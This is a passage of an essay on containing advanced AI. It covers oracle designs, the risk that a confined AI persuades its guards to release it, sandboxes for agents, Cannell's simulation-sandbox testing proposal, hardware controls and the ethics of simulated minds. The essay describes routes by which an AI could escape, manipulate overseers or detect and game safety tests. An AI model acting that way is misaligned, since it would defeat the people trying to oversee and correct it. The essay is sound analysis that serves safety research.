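A trap is an answer with a consequence that the reader doesn't foresee, like the vaccine in Armstrong's story. An AI can set one deliberately only if it understands the subject better than its readers do, but it could also set one by accident.

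Manipulating people may require less ability than defeating the hardware. In the early 2000s, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in typed conversations, and some of the people guarding him agreed to let him out. He kept the transcripts private, so the experiment is hard to interpret. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a language model he was testing, was sentient. He published confidential material about it, invited a lawyer to represent it, and lost his job. LaMDA was much weaker than current models and almost certainly did not plan any of this.

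A company can become dependent on an oracle without anyone having bad intentions. If it follows the oracle's advice on prices, hiring and suppliers for ten years, the employees who could have checked that advice will probably have left. The oracle then controls the company through its advice, the only output it is permitted.

To keep an AI from manipulating people through its answers, the operator can limit the number of bits in each answer or accept only answers that a program can check. The operator can also change how the AI is rewarded, using a design called the counterfactual oracle. Suppose the operator wants to know next month's wheat price. One time in a hundred, chosen at random, a device hides the oracle's answer from everyone. At the end of the month, a program scores the hidden answer against the real price. The other 99 times, people read the answer but the oracle gets no score.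 An oracle that tries only to maximize its score should therefore answer as if nobody will read the answer, since it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

This is a clever design, but it works only for questions whose answers a program can score later. The answers also predict what will happen if nobody reads them, so they are a poor guide when reading the forecast would change what people do. Most importantly, the design assumes that the oracle's only goal is a high score, while the hardware approach was attractive because it required no assumptions about the system's goals.

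Researchers who study a confined AI have a similar problem. They can learn something from each log or tool for examining the inside of the network, but each also gives the AI another way to influence them. They could start with the tests that reveal the most per bit, such as an automatic test that reports a single percentage, and read long transcripts only after the AI has passed. If the AI is a superhuman persuader, having another researcher read its output might even make the test less safe. With current models, the benefit of looking more closely seems much larger than this risk. For example, people learned most of what they know about the July attack from transcripts.

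People who propose containers for superintelligent AI often claim only that containment would delay harm, and the value of a delay depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposes a confinement protocol that might delay the harmful effects of such an AI while people benefit from it. IAI's *The AI containment problem* describes secure long-term confinement as unlikely and expresses the hope of giving researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

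### Agents that need the internet

Many of the most profitable uses of AI require a live connection. An agent that books flights or answers customers has to send information as well as receive it. Even an agent that only reads web pages has to send requests for them. This objection applies to agents of any ability, including those that companies sell now.

One reply is to divide the work. A sealed AI does most of the job using saved copies of the websites and software it needs, and a person or a much simpler program carries out the few steps that require a connection. How much usefulness the AI loses depends on the job. An AI that proves theorems loses almost nothing, one that writsoftware has to wait for someone to copy in new packages, and one that books travel can't do its job without seeing current prices.

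Full isolation is practical for tests and some kinds of research, but most of the agents that people want to buy cannot work without outside connections. Airlock is a compromise for jobs that need a few connections, because its supervisor opens only those on a list. Each connection on the list is also a way out, however, so a list long enough for a general-purpose assistant would give little protection.

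### Competition and false security

Sotala points out that confinement also depends on the people who build an AI wanting to keep it confined, while much of the writing on containment covers only whether a container would hold. One careful group's success may have limited benefit if another group later sets its own AI free.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists reasons someone might release an AI from containment, including profit, pressure from competitors, and criminal or terrorist aims. A company might even put an AI in charge of its business and all its resources. The AI would need to be good enough to run a business, but it wouldn't need to be superintelligent.

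If ten groups can each build a dangerous AI, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of containing it, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Better containers would raise the chance of containment only for the groups that use them.

Companies face much less competitive pressure to skip measures that slow their systems only slightly. Few would lose a market because of Airlock's 11 per cent delay, but nobody could sell a chatbot that encryption had made 10,000 times slower. Lost usefulness is often a bigger disadvantage than lost speed, because customers would rather buy an agent with internet access. Contained testing also takes time, and a laboratory with a six-month lead that spends three months on it gives up half its lead.

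The best answer to this objection is a rule that applies to every developer, so that nobody gains by skipping the container. Such a rule needs verification, since each company or country will want evidence that the others are complying. The methods for checking declared data centres could support such a rule for large developers, but they would do little about a small hidden site.

A container may also encourage people to build an AI they would otherwise not have built. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls oracles "strictly safer" than AIs that can act freely. That is reasonable when comparing the same AI with and without confinement, but making containers available may not be safer overall if it leads people to build more AIs.

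Suppose that without a container, developers have a 10 per cent chance of building a dangerous system, and that the system, if built, would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The overall risk is 5 per cent. With a container, the system would have only a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if built, but the developers feel safe, so the chance that they build it rises to 80 per cent. The overall risk is now 8 per cent. If they were certain to build it either way, the container would reduce the risk from 50 per cent to 10 per cent.

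Whether containers reduce risk depends on whether they lead developers to build dangerous systems they would otherwise avoid. Several companies are already racing to build the most capable systems they can, which suggests that containers mostly don't change that decision, and so reduce the risk. But false security can still affect smaller decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, ran cybersecurity tests in environments they wrongly believed were sealed. The objection about false security is most serious for AI that could cause a catastrophe, because there might be no chance to recover from a single mistaken decision.

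### Raising an AI in a world that hides ours

The most ambitious proposal for contained testing is to raise an AI in an artificial world where it has no reason to suspect ours exists. Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, calls this a simulation sandbox, or "simbox". Tailcalled wanted to hide an AI in a game to contain it, while Cannell's main aim is to find out how an AI treats others when it doesn't know anyone is judging it.

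His proposal works roughly like this:

1. Writers, with help from language models, invent a world with primitive technology. Magic takes the place of advanced technology, so that agents can still make discoveries and gain great power. The simplest version is a text adventure, and later versions would look like Minecraft or a realistic film.
2. Developers place new agents in this world. The agents know only what they learn there.
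3. The agents cooperate and compete until one of them gains decisive power. It then faces a final choice, such as giving up its own life to bring the others back or ruling the world for ever without them.
4. Human judges score how far each agent acted as the others would have wanted. They can inspect the agents' thoughts as well as their actions. The scores never enter the simulated world, so the agents can't learn to please the judges.
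5. Developers repeat this with different designs, then train the best design once more on real-world knowledge and release it.

Cannell also suggests copying the other agents out at the end, showing them the worlds that different winners created, and asking which one they would like to live in. He assumes the agents learn much as people do and reach about human level, or slightly above it in some respects.

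He expects all this to cost little more than ordinary development. If a laboratory needs 20 training runs to find a good design, it can do all 20 in simboxes and add one more outside, which is 5 per cent more runs. In a discussion of the post, he estimated that the extra run would cost under $10 million on the GPUs of 2022. That figure is for a brain-sized model, which might need 10¹⁶ operations per second for the equivalent of 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds), or 10²⁵ operations in total.

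A commenter replied that the data would be the expensive part. Developers train current models on text written by billions of people, but that text is full of information about humans and computers, so a simbox would need a replacement. Producing it might mean simulating something closer to a civilisation than to a single agent. Cannell answered that the agents' own experience is the data. He expected them to need about 20 years of it, and thought that many copies learning in parallel could gather it 100 times faster, in about 73 days.

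Who is right depends on how efficiently the agents learn. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million words in 20 years. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. Cannell thinks a cluster of 1,000 GPUs could run up to 1,000 agents at normal speed if they share most of their memory. At 20,000 words a day each, 1,000 agents would need about 2,000 years to write as much text as Llama 3 learned from. The claim of low cost therefore depends on an AI that learns about as efficiently as a person, while language models need far more data.

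*Blog post review*, a response on the Bayesian Investor blog, calls the simbox promising but expects it to fail by default, mainly because of computing costs. A small village might be enough to reveal a psychopath, but developers would need a larger society to find out how an AI treats outsiders. A comment at the end of the review argues that the test is useless unless the other agents have humanlike minds, and that nobody has such minds to simulate. Language models can now play human characters well enough to weaken this objection. But they learned to do so from the internet, so anything their characters say could bring modern knowledge into the simulated world.

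Cannell isn't very worried that the agents will detect the simulation, because they would lack even the concept of a computer. He argues that a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might at best have become a Plato. He worries more about religion, because an agent that expects a reward in the afterlife for good behaviour has a selfish reason to be kind, so its kindness reveals little about its values. He would therefore design worlds whose inhabitants don't believe in divine judgement of how they treat each other. The review suggests that he may overestimate how closely AIs will resemble humans. It adds that an ambitious agent might come to suspect the simulation if it tried to use a planet's worth of resources and the world couldn't supply them. The developers could make the simulation shut down at that point, but a world with few resources might make the agent less ambitious than it would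 be in ours.

Even if the agents suspect nothing, the results may not transfer to the real world. The review gives less than a 1 per cent chance that an AI would improve itself rapidly outside the simbox after failing to do so inside it. A commenter on Cannell's post was more concerned, because developers can't simulate the effects of a better algorithm that they haven't discovered. Cannell suggested giving agents new algorithms in the form of magic potions once people have discovered them, but this doesn't address what an AI might invent for itself.

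A more basic difficulty comes from Cannell's own view that a mind depends mainly on the data it learns from, and less on its design. A simbox tests the design, but the final training run replaces all the data. So one agent could learn kindness in a medieval fantasy, and another with the same design could learn something else from the modern internet.

A simbox test requires an AI that doesn't know about such tests, and training on internet text almost completely undermines that requirement. Cannell himself advises against putting an AI that "has digested much of our internet" into a simbox, because it could be hard to contain and its awareness would spoil the test. That description fits every leading language model today. These models know what simulations and safety tests are, and their training text probably includes proposals like this one. A laboratory could train a new model on filtered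 text, but it would have to remove subjects that appear in most modern writing, and the model would be much less useful.

Developers can still hide particular facts from a model, such as today's date or whether a request comes from a real customer, and they can make tests resemble ordinary use. This method is much weaker than Cannell's. If a model suspects a test in half of its runs, the results mix its behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. The model may also mistake a test for real use or real use for a test, as in one of Anthropic's incidents, where a model decided that the real internet was fake.

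### Control of the hardware and its secrets

Hardware controls give power to whoever operates them. A regulator that can remotely stop a forbidden training run can also stop a permitted one. A government that exports chips with built-in controls could use them to pressure a customer in a trade dispute. Even a perfect container only keeps the AI under the control of its operator, who may be a dictator.

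Designers can limit this power by dividing it, either by having administrators vote, as Guillotine does, or by splitting a decryption key among several institutions. This works only if the people who share the power are independent, since administrators with the same employer may all obey the same order. Hardware that can do less is also safer. A location check can reveal where a chip is but can't switch it off, so it is less open to abuse but also enforces less.

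Inspections create a second political problem, because an auditor who repeats a company's computations needs its weights and often its customers' prompts. The design by Cankaya and colleagues keeps these from the auditor's staff by repeating the work inside a secure facility. But if one facility served five companies, a single theft could take all their weights. Each company could instead have a facility on its own site, but this would cost more and give the auditor more places to guard against tampering. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to share weights or prompts, but they are still far too slow for large models.

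Both problems exist with today's AI and become more serious as AI becomes more powerful. Companies have weights and customer data worth stealing, and governments use chip exports as a political tool.

### What people might owe to simulated minds

The moral objection assumes that an AI or a simulated character can have experiences, which nobody can reliably test. In *Hacking the Simulation*, Yampolskiy argues that an experiment on conscious beings in a simulation would be unethical, and that its subjects should be able to withdraw. A simbox could hardly allow this, because an agent would have to learn that it was in an experiment before it could ask to leave.

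Cannell accepts that people would owe something to the agents but gives priority to the danger of losing control to a selfish AI. He suggests avoiding or faking pain where possible, and saving every agent that matters morally so people can revive it later. In 2022, storing ten terabytes cost about $100 a year. He expects a humanlike mind to eventually run on about 10 watts, or roughly $10 of electricity a year.

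Saving the agents wouldn't undo what happened to them during the test, and Cannell wants harsh worlds where they must struggle to survive. Developers could fill such a world with simple characters that feel nothing. But if the comment on *Blog post review* is right that only humanlike characters make the test informative, the most useful simboxes would also be the hardest to justify. Ethical concerns could also undermine containment, since Sotala lists them among the reasons people might set an AI free.
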